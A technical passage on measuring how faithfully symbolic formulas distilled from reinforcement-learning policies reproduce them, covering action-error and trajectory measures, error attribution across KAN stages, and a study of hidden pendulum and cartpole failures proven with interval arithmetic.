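The two load-balancing formulas for the throughput reward earn almost identical returns but divide the traffic very differently when the network is congested. Measuring fidelity therefore requires comparing a formula with the policy it came from, action by action. Published results for formulas taken from KAN controllers cover only returns and distributions of network performance, so the evidence below comes from formulas made without KANs, from the theory of imitation learning and, for losses during conversion, from KANs fitted to regression data.

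### Action error, and the states on which to measure it

Let $\pi$ be the original policy (the teacher) and $f$ the formula. The table lists five measures, roughly from weakest to strongest evidence of fidelity. The return gap fits this order least well because it compares results and can be zero even when the other four measures are large.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Action error on the teacher's states | $E_\pi = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (f(s_i)-\pi(s_i))^2}$, with $s_i$ from held-out episodes of $\pi$ |
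| Action error on the formula's states | $E_f$, the same expression with $s_i$ from episodes of $f$ |
| Return gap | $\Delta J = J(\pi) - J(f)$, where $J$ is the average return |
| Trajectory distance | $D = \frac1T\sum_t \lVert s_t^{f}-s_t^{\pi}\rVert$, with both policies starting in the same state |
| Worst-case action difference | $W = \max_{s\in R}\lvert f(s)-\pi(s)\rvert$ over a stated region $R$ |

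With discrete actions, the share of matching actions replaces the squared error.

$E_\pi$ is the easiest measure to compute because it needs only the recorded table. It is also the most common, since, as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, distillation data usually come from the teacher's own episodes. But a low average error can still include large errors in some states. Zernikov's hedging formula for 2015 differed from the agent's hedge by 0.023 on average, but by more than 0.071 in 5% of states. The 95th percentile and the largest error should therefore be reported with the average. The error can also grow if the states change after the fit. His formula for 2017 had an average error of 0.017 in the year used to select it and 0.036 in the year it was used for trading.

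An agreement rate should be compared with the share of states in which the teacher took its most common action. This baseline is easy to compute, and it shows how much better the formula matches the teacher than a policy that always returns that action. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiments of *ReShap*, one of the three agents took the same action throughout its recorded episodes, so a policy that ignored the screen and always returned that action would agree with this agent in 100% of the recorded states.

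The test states also need to be ones the agent encounters. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* reports a formula for a simulated grazing creature, which moves left, up or right toward the most grass, and moves down once its age exceeds all three grass levels. The formula matched 509 of the creature's 512 actions on random inputs, each number drawn independently between 0 and 1. With so few errors, the true error rate on such inputs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.7%. During the creature's life, its age rises steadily and its position determines all three grass readings together, so the error rate there could be higher or lower. Two of the three errors replaced "right" with "left", and an agreement rate counts these reversals the same as any other mistake.

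Measuring the error on the formula's own states requires running the formula and querying the teacher in every state it reaches. This can reveal errors that don't appear on the teacher's states. The student from the earlier example learned the torque $-2.9\,\theta$ from a teacher that always returned the rod along one line, and its error on the teacher's states is zero. But when the rod starts to fall under the student's control, the velocity grows with the angle, at $\omega \approx 2.5\,\theta$, and the teacher would apply about $-13.4\,\theta$. At 0.1 radians from upright, the two torques already differ by 1.05, more than half the motor's limit.

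A value of $E_f$ far above $E_\pi$ therefore suggests distribution shift. $E_f$ can still understate a problem if episodes end at failure, because an episode in which the pole falls after 20 steps contributes 20 rows, while one in which it stays up contributes 500. Averaging within each episode first helps. Far from the teacher's training data, a large difference between the formula's action and the teacher's may mean that the teacher's is the bad one.

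### Why equal returns prove little

The return adds up rewards over an episode, and $J$ averages returns over episodes, so differences can cancel at both steps. Suppose the teacher earns −100 and −200 from two starting states, while the formula earns −200 and −100. The return gap is zero, although the two differ by 100 in every episode. The average absolute difference between paired episodes would reveal this, but it would miss policies that take different actions and earn the same return in every episode. Policies with equal returns in one test may also perform differently under other conditions. The pendulum formula that divides by $\cos\theta$ scored −150, close to a network's −149, but when Cyranka and colleagues changed the simulator's integration method, the formula scored −703 and the network −138.

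A policy's return can change substantially even when its actions barely change. Zernikov smoothed his agents' hedges before fitting formulas to some of them. The smoothing changed the hedge by only 0.006 on average, and the correlation with the original stayed above 0.997 in every year. But in 2017 it raised the reward by 0.38, almost as much as the agent's 0.41 lead over the standard Black-Scholes hedge that year.

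The smoothed policy's higher return is an improvement in control, but it counts against fidelity, because a return 0.38 above the original policy's differs from it by as much as one 0.38 below. A trader should prefer the smoothed policy, but it may mislead someone who has to explain why the original agent lost money on a particular day, since it may not have made the losing trade. A report should therefore print the sign of the return gap and should not describe a negative gap as "better than perfect" fidelity.

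Failing where the agent fails is better evidence that a formula follows the agent's policy than matching its average performance. Zernikov's formulas lost significantly to Black-Scholes only where the agents had too, on reward in 2022 and on ordinary variance in 2023. A formula that traded well without following the agent's policy would have no particular reason to fail in the same years and on the same measures.

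### Trajectories and worst cases

Trajectory distance compares what the two controllers do to the system over time. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a version that includes the actions:

$$\text{trajectory error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left\{1,\ \lVert s_t^{f}-s_t^{\pi}\rVert^2+\lVert a_t^{f}-a_t^{\pi}\rVert^2\right\}\right]$$

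The average is over starting states, and the limit of 1 per step keeps a single runaway episode from dominating it. The state variables need scaling first, and for the pendulum, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ work better than $\theta$. If the environment is random, both controllers must be tested on the same random events, such as the same traffic.

A small distance between the formula's and the teacher's trajectories is strong evidence that the formula follows the teacher from the starting states tested, but a large distance is harder to interpret. If the formula produces the same swing as the teacher 0.1 seconds later, the angles differ by 0.5 radians whenever the rod moves at 5 radians per second, though the delay may not matter. A large distance can also arise near the hanging position, where a tiny difference in torque can determine whether the rod first swings left or right. Plots of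 a few paired trajectories usually show whether the cause is timing, direction or a real failure.

All of these measures depend on a sample, so they can miss a large difference in a state that no episode reached. The worst-case difference covers a whole region of states. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) writes it as a maximisation problem for a solver. The reference there is an optimisation-based controller, and the copy is a neural network. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) prove that if a reference policy is stable and the worst-case difference is small enough, the copy is stable too. They demonstrate their method on a power converter.

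Their solvers need policies that such programs can represent, for instance networks made of straight-line pieces. Sines and cubic splines don't qualify directly. In two dimensions a grid will do. If $f-\pi$ changes by at most $K$ when every state variable changes by at most one unit, and every point of the region lies within $r$ of a grid point in each variable, then

$$W \le \max_{\text{grid}}\lvert f-\pi\rvert + K r$$

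With $K = 20$, a slack of 0.1 in the torque requires $r = 0.005$ and therefore a spacing of 0.01. The pendulum then needs about a million points, which a computer can evaluate quickly. With ten inputs, even 100 points per input would make $10^{20}$ points in total.

The worst case, $W$, can be too strict a measure. Suppose the teacher switches abruptly from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other, and the formula switches at an angle 0.001 radians away. $W$ is then 4, the largest value possible, even though the two controllers may behave almost identically. The region where the two are compared should include the states that disturbances can produce, but if it extends beyond the teacher's training data, $W$ also measures agreement with actions that the formula shouldn't copy.

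### Attributing the error to a stage

Distillation through a KAN produces four controllers: the teacher $\pi$, the spline KAN $k$, the symbolic KAN $g$ with a formula on every edge, and the final formula $f$ after rounding and simplification. The total error is exactly the sum of three changes:

$$f-\pi = (k-\pi) + (g-k) + (f-g)$$

Their sizes don't add up in the same way, because one stage can cancel the error of another. A fair division multiplies each change $d_j$ by the total error $d = f-\pi$ in every state and averages:

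$$\text{share of stage } j = \frac{\sum_i d_j(s_i)\,d(s_i)}{\sum_i d(s_i)^2}$$

The shares always add up to 100%, and a negative share means that the stage partly offset the others. Here is an example with two states and made-up torques:

| Controller | Torque in state A | Torque in state B | RMS change from the previous stage | Share of final squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.00 | −0.50 | | |
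| Spline KAN | 1.10 | −0.45 | 0.079 | −10% |
| Symbolic KAN | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.146 | 106% |
| Final formula | 0.92 | −0.38 | 0.020 | 4% |

The final formula has a root-mean-square error of 0.102. The KAN's error looks substantial, but converting the KAN to a formula introduced a larger error in the opposite direction, so a more accurate KAN would not necessarily have given a better formula. The effort should go into choosing the functions. This calculation requires evaluating all four controllers on the same states, and it is worth doing once on the teacher's states and once on the final formula's.

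The same approach works for returns. Running all four controllers from the same starting states gives three differences in return that add up exactly to the return gap. A KAN trained directly as an actor has no first stage. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, the small difference in return between the KAN and its formula combines the effects of choosing functions, removing minor inputs and any rounding, so readers can't tell which of them mattered.

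In regression, replacing splines with formulas often reduces accuracy. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Transistor Compact Modeling* (2025) reports a substantial loss at this step and explains that basic functions rarely fit the splines of a network trained on complex data. Rounding can be just as harmful. In Bakker and Mohammad's 56-term pendulum polynomial, it multiplied the squared error by 30. Rearranging the formula algebraically adds no error, but deleting a small term is an approximation, and the error it introduces should be counted.

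Accuracy can be checked at more points in a longer pipeline. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) fits the prices of bonds that insure against catastrophes. It prunes the KAN, refits it, refines the spline grid, sets the formulas and then tunes their constants. It evaluates the final formula on validation data by several measures, including relative price error. Recording the same measures after every stage would add little work and show where accuracy was lost.

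A common stopping rule compares the losses of the symbolic and spline KANs, which can miss differences between their outputs. Sovrano and colleagues, for example, aim for a symbolic KAN whose validation loss exceeds the spline KAN's by no more than a small tolerance. If the spline KAN's torque is always 0.1 above the teacher's and the symbolic KAN's is always 0.1 below it, their losses against the teacher are equal and the rule is satisfied, but their torques differ by 0.2. This difference matters when the spline KAN is the deployed controller.

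### How action errors grow in a closed loop

Action errors matter because they move the system, and a bound shows how far. Let $F(s,a)$ be the state that follows state $s$ and action $a$. The teacher and the formula start in the same state and reach the states $s_t$ and $z_t$, and the gap between them is $e_t = \lVert z_t - s_t\rVert$. Adding and subtracting $F(z_t,\pi(z_t))$, the state that would follow if the teacher took over at $z_t$ for one step, gives

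$$z_{t+1}-s_{t+1} = \bigl[F(z_t,f(z_t))-F(z_t,\pi(z_t))\bigr] + \bigl[F(z_t,\pi(z_t))-F(s_t,\pi(s_t))\bigr]$$

The left-hand bracket is the effect of one wrong action. If a change in the action shifts the next state by at most $B$ times that change, and the action error is at most $\varepsilon$, this bracket is at most $B\varepsilon$. The right-hand bracket is what happens to the existing gap under the teacher's control. If one controlled step stretches any gap by at most a factor $L$, this bracket is at most $Le_t$. Together,

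$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + B\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{and so}\qquad e_T \le B\,\varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

for $L \ne 1$. With $B = 1$ and 200 steps, the gap is at most about $20\,\varepsilon$ if $L = 0.95$, exactly $200\,\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$, and about $346{,}000\,\varepsilon$ if $L = 1.05$. An action error of 0.01 thus leads to a gap of at most 0.2 in a system that contracts by 5% per step. In one that expands by 5%, the bound is about 3,460, which is useless.

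The true value is often below this upper bound because real errors often change sign and partly cancel. The bound holds only if $L$ and $B$ are valid in all the states concerned and $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the largest error in any state that the formula visits. The average error on the teacher's states is not a substitute for $\varepsilon$.

The value of $L$ depends on how one measures distance. Near upright, the pendulum under the formula of Cyranka and colleagues (here in the role of the teacher) follows the linear rule

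$$\theta_{t+1} \approx 0.976\,\theta_t + 0.034\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} \approx -0.474\,\theta_t + 0.687\,\omega_t$$

at the simulator's step of 0.05 seconds. In plain units of radians and radians per second, a gap can grow by 13% in one step because an error in the angle quickly turns into velocity. With $L = 1.13$, the bound after 200 steps is tens of billions times $\varepsilon$. Yet every gap eventually shrinks. Any state is a sum of two parts, one with $\omega \approx -2.2\,\theta$ and one with $\omega \approx -6.2\,\theta$, which shrink by 10% and 24% per step. Applying the bound to each part separately limits the error in the angle to $0.67\,\varepsilon$.

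If the torque error is at most 0.1, the rod therefore stays within 0.067 radians, or about 4 degrees, of the teacher's path. This bound is conservative, because even the worst case, a constant error, shifts the angle by only about 2 degrees. The calculation holds only near upright and while the torque stays within the motor's limits. During the swing-up, the teacher adds energy and small gaps can grow, so there is no comparable guarantee for the whole task.

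Zhang and colleagues use a stability condition that allows for such temporary growth. It requires that, for any two runs with states $x_t$, $x'_t$ and inputs $u_t$, $u'_t$,

$$\lVert x_t-x_t'\rVert \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1-x_1'\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k-u_k'\rVert$$

with $\rho$ below 1. The constant $C$ covers the initial growth and $\rho$ the later decay. Applied to the system under the teacher's control, with the formula's action errors as the inputs, the condition gives a gap of at most $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ from equal starts.

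A stable teacher doesn't make imitation safe. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* by constructing smooth systems that are stable both on their own and under the teacher's control. In these systems, for every smooth deterministic imitator that learns only from the teacher's trajectories, the error in use can exceed the error on the teacher's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This doesn't contradict the bound, because $\varepsilon$ itself grows as the imitator leaves the recorded states. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

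Most extracted formulas are smooth and deterministic, so the result applies to them in principle. But it describes constructed worst cases and assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't query the teacher in new states. Policy extraction usually allows such queries, for instance with DAgger. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently spread-out training data avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues obtain such data by adding noise to the teacher's actions as it runs but recording the actions without the noise. On HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate iterative methods. Held-out episodes recorded in the same way make a better test set than undisturbed ones, because they contain the small deviations a controller has to recover from.

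### Policies that choose at random

If the teacher draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a formula for $\mu$ can have zero action error and still omit the randomness. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, introduced earlier as a training loss, does register the omission. For a formula with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_f)^2}{2\sigma_f^2} - \frac12$$

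With equal means, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma_f = 0.1$, the divergence is 10.4. It grows without limit as $\sigma_f$ approaches zero, so it is infinite for a stochastic teacher and a formula that gives only the mean. Such a formula can fairly be compared with the noise-free teacher if that is the version people deploy. Otherwise the extraction needs a second formula, for $\sigma(s)$.

The divergence also shows when an error in the mean matters. If both standard deviations are 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the mean torque gives a divergence of 0.02. If both are 0.05, the same error gives 2, because the teacher would rarely choose a torque that far from its mean.

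With discrete actions, agreement on the most probable action can understate or overstate how closely a formula matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher chooses left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49. A formula that assigns them 0.49 and 0.51 disagrees about the top action, although its KL divergence from the teacher is only 0.0008. If the formula instead assigns 0.99 and 0.01, it agrees about the top action, but the divergence rises to 1.57. If the teacher samples its actions, the final comparison has to use the teacher's original probabilities, even if training used the low temperature that *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* recommends.

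Random draws also add noise to trajectory comparisons. If both policies compute their action as $\mu + \sigma\xi$ and use the same random number $\xi$ at each step, the remaining distance between their trajectories comes from differences between the policies.

### A reporting protocol

A report on an extracted formula should let a reader judge fidelity, performance and length separately. The following protocol needs no methods beyond those above:

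1. Name the source policy, and state whether the comparison uses its noise-free or its random version.
2. Repeat the extraction with several seeds, say ten, while keeping the teacher fixed. Report the median and the worst result. Then repeat it for a few separately trained teachers.
3. Run the teacher, the formula and the intermediate controllers from the same starting states, with the same random events. Report both action errors, the return gap with its sign, and the trajectory distance.
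4. Repeat step 3 from disturbed starts, such as an upright rod with a sudden velocity, and report how often each controller recovers.
5. State the region and the result of any worst-case search.
6. Plot the error against the length of the formula and mark the formula chosen.
7. Fit a linear law and a small MLP to the same decisions, give them the same tuning, and test them in the same way.

Running both controllers on the same episodes can make a test much more sensitive. With 100 separate episodes per controller, the difference in throughput reward between Singh and colleagues' KAN and its formula has a standard error of about 0.23. If the two controllers' returns had a correlation of 0.95 on identical traffic, the standard error would fall to about 0.05. Confidence intervals also have to account for shared conditions. Zernikov resamples whole 21-day periods and then the options within them,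 because options in the same period are subject to the same market conditions. For rollouts, the corresponding unit to resample is the episode rather than the time step.

Repeating training with different random seeds helps show whether a result comes from the task or from chance in one network. Zernikov trained three agents for each test year, and in 2022 all three earned significantly less reward than Black-Scholes. This result is about the agents, so the extraction also needs to be repeated with different seeds.

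The plot of error against length matters especially for KANs, because a table of errors alone can favour KAN formulas that are much longer than the alternatives. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) compared KAN formulas with another kind of symbolic predictor on four prediction datasets, not control tasks. The KAN formulas had slightly lower errors on three of the datasets but were much longer, with average complexity scores from about 100 to almost 900.

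Comparing the formula with the baselines shows how much its complexity improves the match to the teacher. If the linear law $-8.2\,\theta - 2.1\,\omega$ matches a pendulum teacher almost as closely as the formula does, most of the test states are probably near upright, and the comparison reveals little about the swing-up. The small MLP helps identify the source of the formula's error. If the MLP's error is as large, the cause is probably compression or poor data, and if it is much smaller, the cause is probably the restriction to short formulas.

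Zernikov's own baseline was a correction to Black-Scholes that traders already knew, with three fitted coefficients. On average, it achieved nearly three quarters of the agents' lead in reward but only about two fifths of their reduction in downside variance (on a logarithmic scale). Judged by reward alone, the correction would seem to capture most of what the agents had learned.

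## Tuning the constants and testing for hidden control failures

A formula that closely matches the teacher on average may still control poorly, so engineers often adjust its constants again to raise its return. The fullest study of this step, and of the failures that can remain after it, is by Cyranka and colleagues (2023). They produced their own formulas with PySR and also tested one published formula, which had been found by searching directly for high return. None of these formulas came from a KAN, and nobody appears to have published comparable tests of one that did.

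### Tuning for return

Cyranka and colleagues studied the pendulum and the cartpole swing-up, in which a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. For both tasks, they fitted formulas of various lengths to a TD3 network's actions, then changed only the constants in each formula to maximise the average return.

On the pendulum, the untuned regression gave a mean return of −1,061, halfway between the teacher's −149 and the −1,974 of a rod that hangs motionless. Tuning the constants raised this to −207 ± 183 with gradients and to −165 ± 113 with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. The untuned regression plausibly did poorly because it used states from the replay buffer. Many of these date from early exploration, and the squared error weights them as heavily as the states in which the controller has to catch the rod.

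Gradient tuning needs a simulator that software can differentiate. Let $c$ be the constants, $f_c$ the formula and $F$ the function that computes the next state. The effect of the constants on the state then builds up from step to step:

$$\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial c} = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial s}\right)\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial c}$$

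The first term carries forward the effect of earlier torques, and the second adds the effect of the current one. This is efficient when it works, but it has two weaknesses on the pendulum. While the torque is at its limit, a small change in the constants doesn't change it, so $\partial F/\partial a$ is zero and the step adds nothing directly to the gradient. Each step also multiplies the accumulated effect by the bracket, up to 200 times per episode, so gradients can become huge during the swing-up.

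CMA-ES uses only the returns. It draws a batch of candidate constants from a normal distribution, runs each candidate in the simulator, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have recently helped before drawing the next batch. Clipping and jumps in the formula cause no problems, but the method has to learn the shape of the distribution. Describing that shape takes 10 independent numbers for four constants and 3,240 for the 80 constants of an unsimplified 20-curve KAN, so simplification should come before tuning.

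Neither method looks at the teacher any more, and the constants can drift wherever the return is higher or merely no lower. The two tuned formulas have the same structure, which makes the drift easy to see:

$$a_{\text{gradient}} \approx -2.5\,\omega\cos\theta - 8.0\sin\theta\cos\theta - 0.69\sin\theta$$

$$a_{\text{CMA}} \approx -2.1\,\omega\cos\theta - 8.4\sin\theta\cos\theta + 0.24\sin\theta$$

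They behave similarly near upright. But when the rod is momentarily still at 90 degrees, the first pushes it towards upright with a torque of 0.69 and the second pushes it away with a torque of 0.24, so at least one must differ from the teacher. Cyranka and colleagues report no action errors before or after tuning.

If the formula also has to explain the teacher, the tuning can include a penalty:

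$$\text{maximise}\quad J(f_c) - \lambda\,E_f^2$$

where $J$ is the average return and $E_f$ the action error on the states that the formula visits. Several values of $\lambda$ would show how much fidelity each gain in return costs. The study did not try this.

### A different integration scheme

A simulator advances the pendulum in small steps of length $h$. The training simulator uses the semi-implicit Euler scheme, which updates the velocity first and then moves the angle with the new velocity. The explicit Euler scheme moves the angle with the old velocity:

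$$\text{semi-implicit: } \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + h\,\omega_{k+1} \qquad\qquad \text{explicit: } \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + h\,\omega_k$$

Both approximate the same equation of motion. Cyranka and colleagues ran each controller for 100 episodes under both schemes, at the training step of 0.05 seconds and at half that step. In the table, the returns for the smaller step are divided by two.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 (training) | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025 | Explicit, 0.025 |
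|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Formula tuned with CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
| Formula tuned with gradients | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |
| Published formula, with division by $\cos\theta$ | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |

The division by two is needed because the printed returns for the smaller step seem to add up twice as many rewards. The teacher's return doubles from −149 to −298, and the printed returns on the cartpole reach 764, although 500 steps can earn at most 500. After this correction, halving the step hardly changes the average return under the semi-implicit scheme. Cyranka and colleagues count the halved step among the changes that damage the formulas, but the damage comes from the explicit scheme.

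This is because each explicit step multiplies the energy of a free rod swinging slightly around its hanging position by $1 + 15h^2$. At $h = 0.05$, the energy grows by 3.75% per step and doubles in about a second. The semi-implicit scheme has no such steady gain. The explicit test is therefore partly a test against false physics, and a formula that fails it at $h = 0.05$ might still work on a real machine. However, the teacher network worked under the same false physics without any loss.

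The averages also hide two very different kinds of episode. For the published formula, the worst run the study found under the explicit scheme lost 5,391 points in 1,000 steps, or about 1,080 per 200-step episode. If 60% of episodes went this badly and the rest earned the usual −150, the mean would be about −710 and the standard deviation about 455, close to the reported −703 and 445. The formula probably controls the rod normally from some starts and fails completely from most others.

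### Rods that keep spinning and rods that get stuck

Cyranka and colleagues call a run a persistent solution if it stays more than a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ from the target state for the whole episode. If the run also returns exactly to an earlier state, it is a periodic orbit, which repeats forever because the same state always leads to the same torque. The periodic orbits they found for the pendulum are full rotations in which the rod passes through upright too fast to stop there.

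The formula shows how this can happen. The energy $\tfrac12\omega^2 + 15\cos\theta$ changes only through the motor, by $3a$ per radian of rotation. When the rod spins in the positive direction, the dominant term $-\omega\cos\theta$ brakes it in the upper half of the circle and drives it in the lower half. With the torque at its limit of 2, the motor removes about $6\pi \approx 19$ units of energy in the upper half and adds about the same amount in the lower half. The rule that swings the rod up from rest therefore also keeps a spinning rod in motion. The motor can stop the rod near the top only if the rod passes upright at less than about 1.6 radians per second. Because the energy removed and added nearly cancel, a small energy gain from the integration scheme can determine whether the rod slows enough to be stopped.

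For the published formula, Cyranka and colleagues proved that such orbits exist under the explicit scheme at 0.05 seconds and under both schemes at 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001 seconds. At the smallest step, one rotation takes 1.84 seconds under one scheme and 1.87 under the other, which suggests that the orbit comes from the pendulum's equations, not the integration scheme. In the coarse training simulator, the rod settled upright in all 100 of the runs they plotted, so those runs didn't reveal the fault that appears in more accurate simulations.

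The gradient-tuned formula has proven orbits even in the training simulator. One takes 37 steps per turn, with a penalty of at least 0.19 points at every step. The CMA-ES formula has proven orbits only under the explicit scheme. The paper's appendix lists ten tuned formulas of different lengths, and every one has a proven orbit under that scheme at a step of about 0.05 seconds, so a few extra terms did not remove the fault.

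One of the shorter formulas fails differently. It is approximately

$$a = -2.2\,\omega\cos\theta - 6.4\sin\theta$$

About 24 degrees from the hanging position, the policy outputs a torque of −2.5, which the simulator limits to −2. At that angle, the motor's maximum torque balances gravity, so the rod stays still. If the rod moves slightly, the torque remains at its limit and can't add energy to the motion. The proven solution starts at this angle with a velocity of 0.198 and gets a total reward of −7,483 over 1,000 steps.

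A linear approximation suggests that about 0.6% of starts fall into this trap if starting angles cover the whole circle evenly and starting velocities run from −1 to 1. A test of 100 random episodes would miss it more than half the time. The longer formulas above avoid the trap because the term $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ changes sign near the bottom and reverses the torque.

Some persistent solutions don't matter in practice. The worst result for a tuned formula in the training simulator is −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, or $-1000\,\pi^2$, which is the score of a rod that hangs perfectly still. The formula gives zero torque in that position. Under the CMA-ES formula, a small displacement from it grows more than twentyfold per second, so a real rod would soon start to swing. Runs that began extremely close to this position took roughly 9 to 11 seconds to settle upright, about as long as a whole training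 episode.

### How the search finds failures and interval arithmetic proves them

Cyranka and colleagues use CMA-ES again to search for bad runs, this time varying the starting angle and velocity to maximize the total penalty, which for the pendulum is the negative of the reward. They repeat the search several times, sort the worst runs, and use Newton's method to look for a periodic orbit near each one. A computer-assisted proof then checks that the solution exists and isn't a product of rounding errors.

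The proofs rely on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true values. If $x$ lies in [0.1, 0.2] and $y$ in [0.3, 0.4], then $x+y$ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and $xy$ in [0.03, 0.08]. To prove that a persistent solution exists, the computer starts the simulator from a tiny interval, calculates every step this way, and checks that the whole interval stays away from the target. The intervals widen as the steps accumulate, and one pendulum run of 1,000 steps needed numbers with 163 binary digits, compared with 53 in ordinary double precision.

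A periodic orbit requires a different proof, because a widening interval can't show that a run returns exactly to its start. Cyranka and colleagues write all the states of the orbit as one long vector $X$. The function $G(X)$ gives the difference between each state and the state the simulator computes from the previous one, with a full turn subtracted at the end. $X$ is an orbit when $G(X) = 0$. A pendulum orbit of 37 steps gives 74 equations in 74 unknowns.

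Ordinary computation supplies an approximate solution $\bar x$ and a matrix $A$ that approximates the inverse of the derivative of $G$. Interval arithmetic then provides three upper bounds. $Y$ bounds the size of a Newton correction, $Z_0$ the error in the approximate inverse, and $Z_2$ the change of the derivative within a distance $r^*$ of $\bar x$. If

$$Z_0 + Z_2 < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{Y}{1-Z_0-Z_2} \le r^*$$

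then the map $x \mapsto x - A\,G(x)$ pulls points near $\bar x$ closer together, and exactly one true solution lies within $Y/(1-Z_0-Z_2)$ of $\bar x$.

The same test works on a single equation. For example, it can prove that $x^2 - 2 = 0$ has a solution near 1.414. Choosing $A = 0.35$ and $r^* = 0.01$ gives $Y \approx 0.00021$, $Z_0 \approx 0.010$ and $Z_2 = 0.007$. The conditions hold, so a solution exists within about 0.00022 of 1.414. This is correct, since $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41421$.

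These proofs are strong evidence about the simulator, but they don't prove anything about a physical pendulum. Some of them also treat the step size as an unknown, so the proven orbit has a slightly different step size from the nominal one. Cyranka and colleagues argue that solutions found by evolutionary search must be stable, meaning that nearby runs stay nearby. However, the theorem proves only existence, and the motionless hanging rod is a counterexample to their claim. The plotted simulations are better evidence that some orbits attract other runs.

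### Cartpole, and whether more parameters bring robustness

On the pendulum, using the explicit scheme with a 0.05-second time step, returns improve with controller size, from formulas with four constants to a network with about 50 parameters and then one with more than 100,000. Cyranka and colleagues conjecture from this that robustness grows with the number of parameters. (A sentence in their introduction mistakenly states the reverse.) The average returns on the cartpole swing-up also fit this conjecture. In its training simulator, which uses the explicit scheme with a 0.01-second time step, the formula scored 334 ± 37, a network with 25 hidden neurons 333 ± 79 and the teacher 383 ± 9. Under the semi-implicit scheme, these scores fell to 220, 273 and 381.

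The worst-case searches fit much less well. In these searches, the penalty also counts the speeds of the cart and pole, and the run continues after the cart leaves its track. The next table shows the highest penalties found over 2,000 steps, where negative values are good.

| Scheme and step | Formula | Small network | Teacher network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, 0.01 (training) | 29,878 | 521 | −227 |
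| Semi-implicit, 0.01 | 41,447 | 2,684,697 | −307 |
| Explicit, 0.005 | 8,694 | 2,344 | 1,182 |
| Semi-implicit, 0.005 | 11,204 | 798,442 | 396,075 |

Under the semi-implicit scheme, the small network's worst run is far worse than the formula's at both step sizes, and so is the teacher's at 0.005 seconds. The penalty grows with the square of the speed, so a single runaway cart can produce an enormous value, though such runs can be rare. At 0.01 seconds under the same scheme, the small network did badly mainly in a few episodes, and its penalty averaged 1,413 with a standard deviation of 9,670. The formula did badly in general, with an average of 3,123 ± 720.

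Each entry is only a lower bound on how bad the controller can get, because a search can miss the worst run. Some values also differ between parts of the paper. For the small network at 0.005 seconds, the appendix lists a penalty ten times as high as the main text does. The theorem on the formula's bad runs gives bounds ten times as high as the appendix does, but the plotted example agrees with the appendix.

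The formula has a visible weakness that has little to do with parameter count:

$$a = \frac{6.76\sin\theta + 3.62\,\dot\theta}{-0.75\,(3.25\sin\theta + 0.66\,\dot\theta)(9.13\sin\theta + 1.20\,\dot\theta) - 0.14}$$

The formula contains the pole's angle and angular velocity but not the cart's position or speed, so it gives the same push whether the cart is in the middle of the track or about to run off the end. In the plotted failure, the pole stays almost upright while the cart runs away. The penalty of 37,746 for that run corresponds to a typical cart speed of about 6 metres per second. A reader can predict this failure from the formula without a simulation. The two shorter cartpole formulas in the appendix also omit the cart's position and speed.

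The teacher network also has periodic orbits, at step sizes within 2% of the nominal ones. The pole rocks by 3 to 4 degrees around upright in these orbits, which is a minor flaw rather than a failure. Cyranka and colleagues believe this was the first proof of a periodic orbit for a deep network controller.

The study provides good evidence that these formulas were more fragile than their teachers on average, but it doesn't isolate the number of parameters as the cause. The controllers also differ in their inputs, in how they were fitted and in whether they divide by values close to zero, and the study covers only two tasks. A fairer experiment would compare formulas and networks of several sizes, give them the same inputs and tuning budget, and repeat the training with different seeds. No independent replication appears to have been published. The result counts against the expectation in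 Landajuela and colleagues' abstract that short symbolic policies behave predictably.

### Tests for an extracted formula

The time step and the integrator need separate tests. Cyranka and colleagues set the interval between control decisions equal to the simulator's step, so halving the step also doubled how often the controller could act. A cleaner test holds the pendulum's torque fixed for 0.05 seconds, as a machine with that control rate would, and divides that interval into 10 or 50 simulation steps. All episodes should last the same number of seconds, and the score should be the average reward per second. If the result keeps changing as the steps shrink, the formula depends on the simulator's errors.

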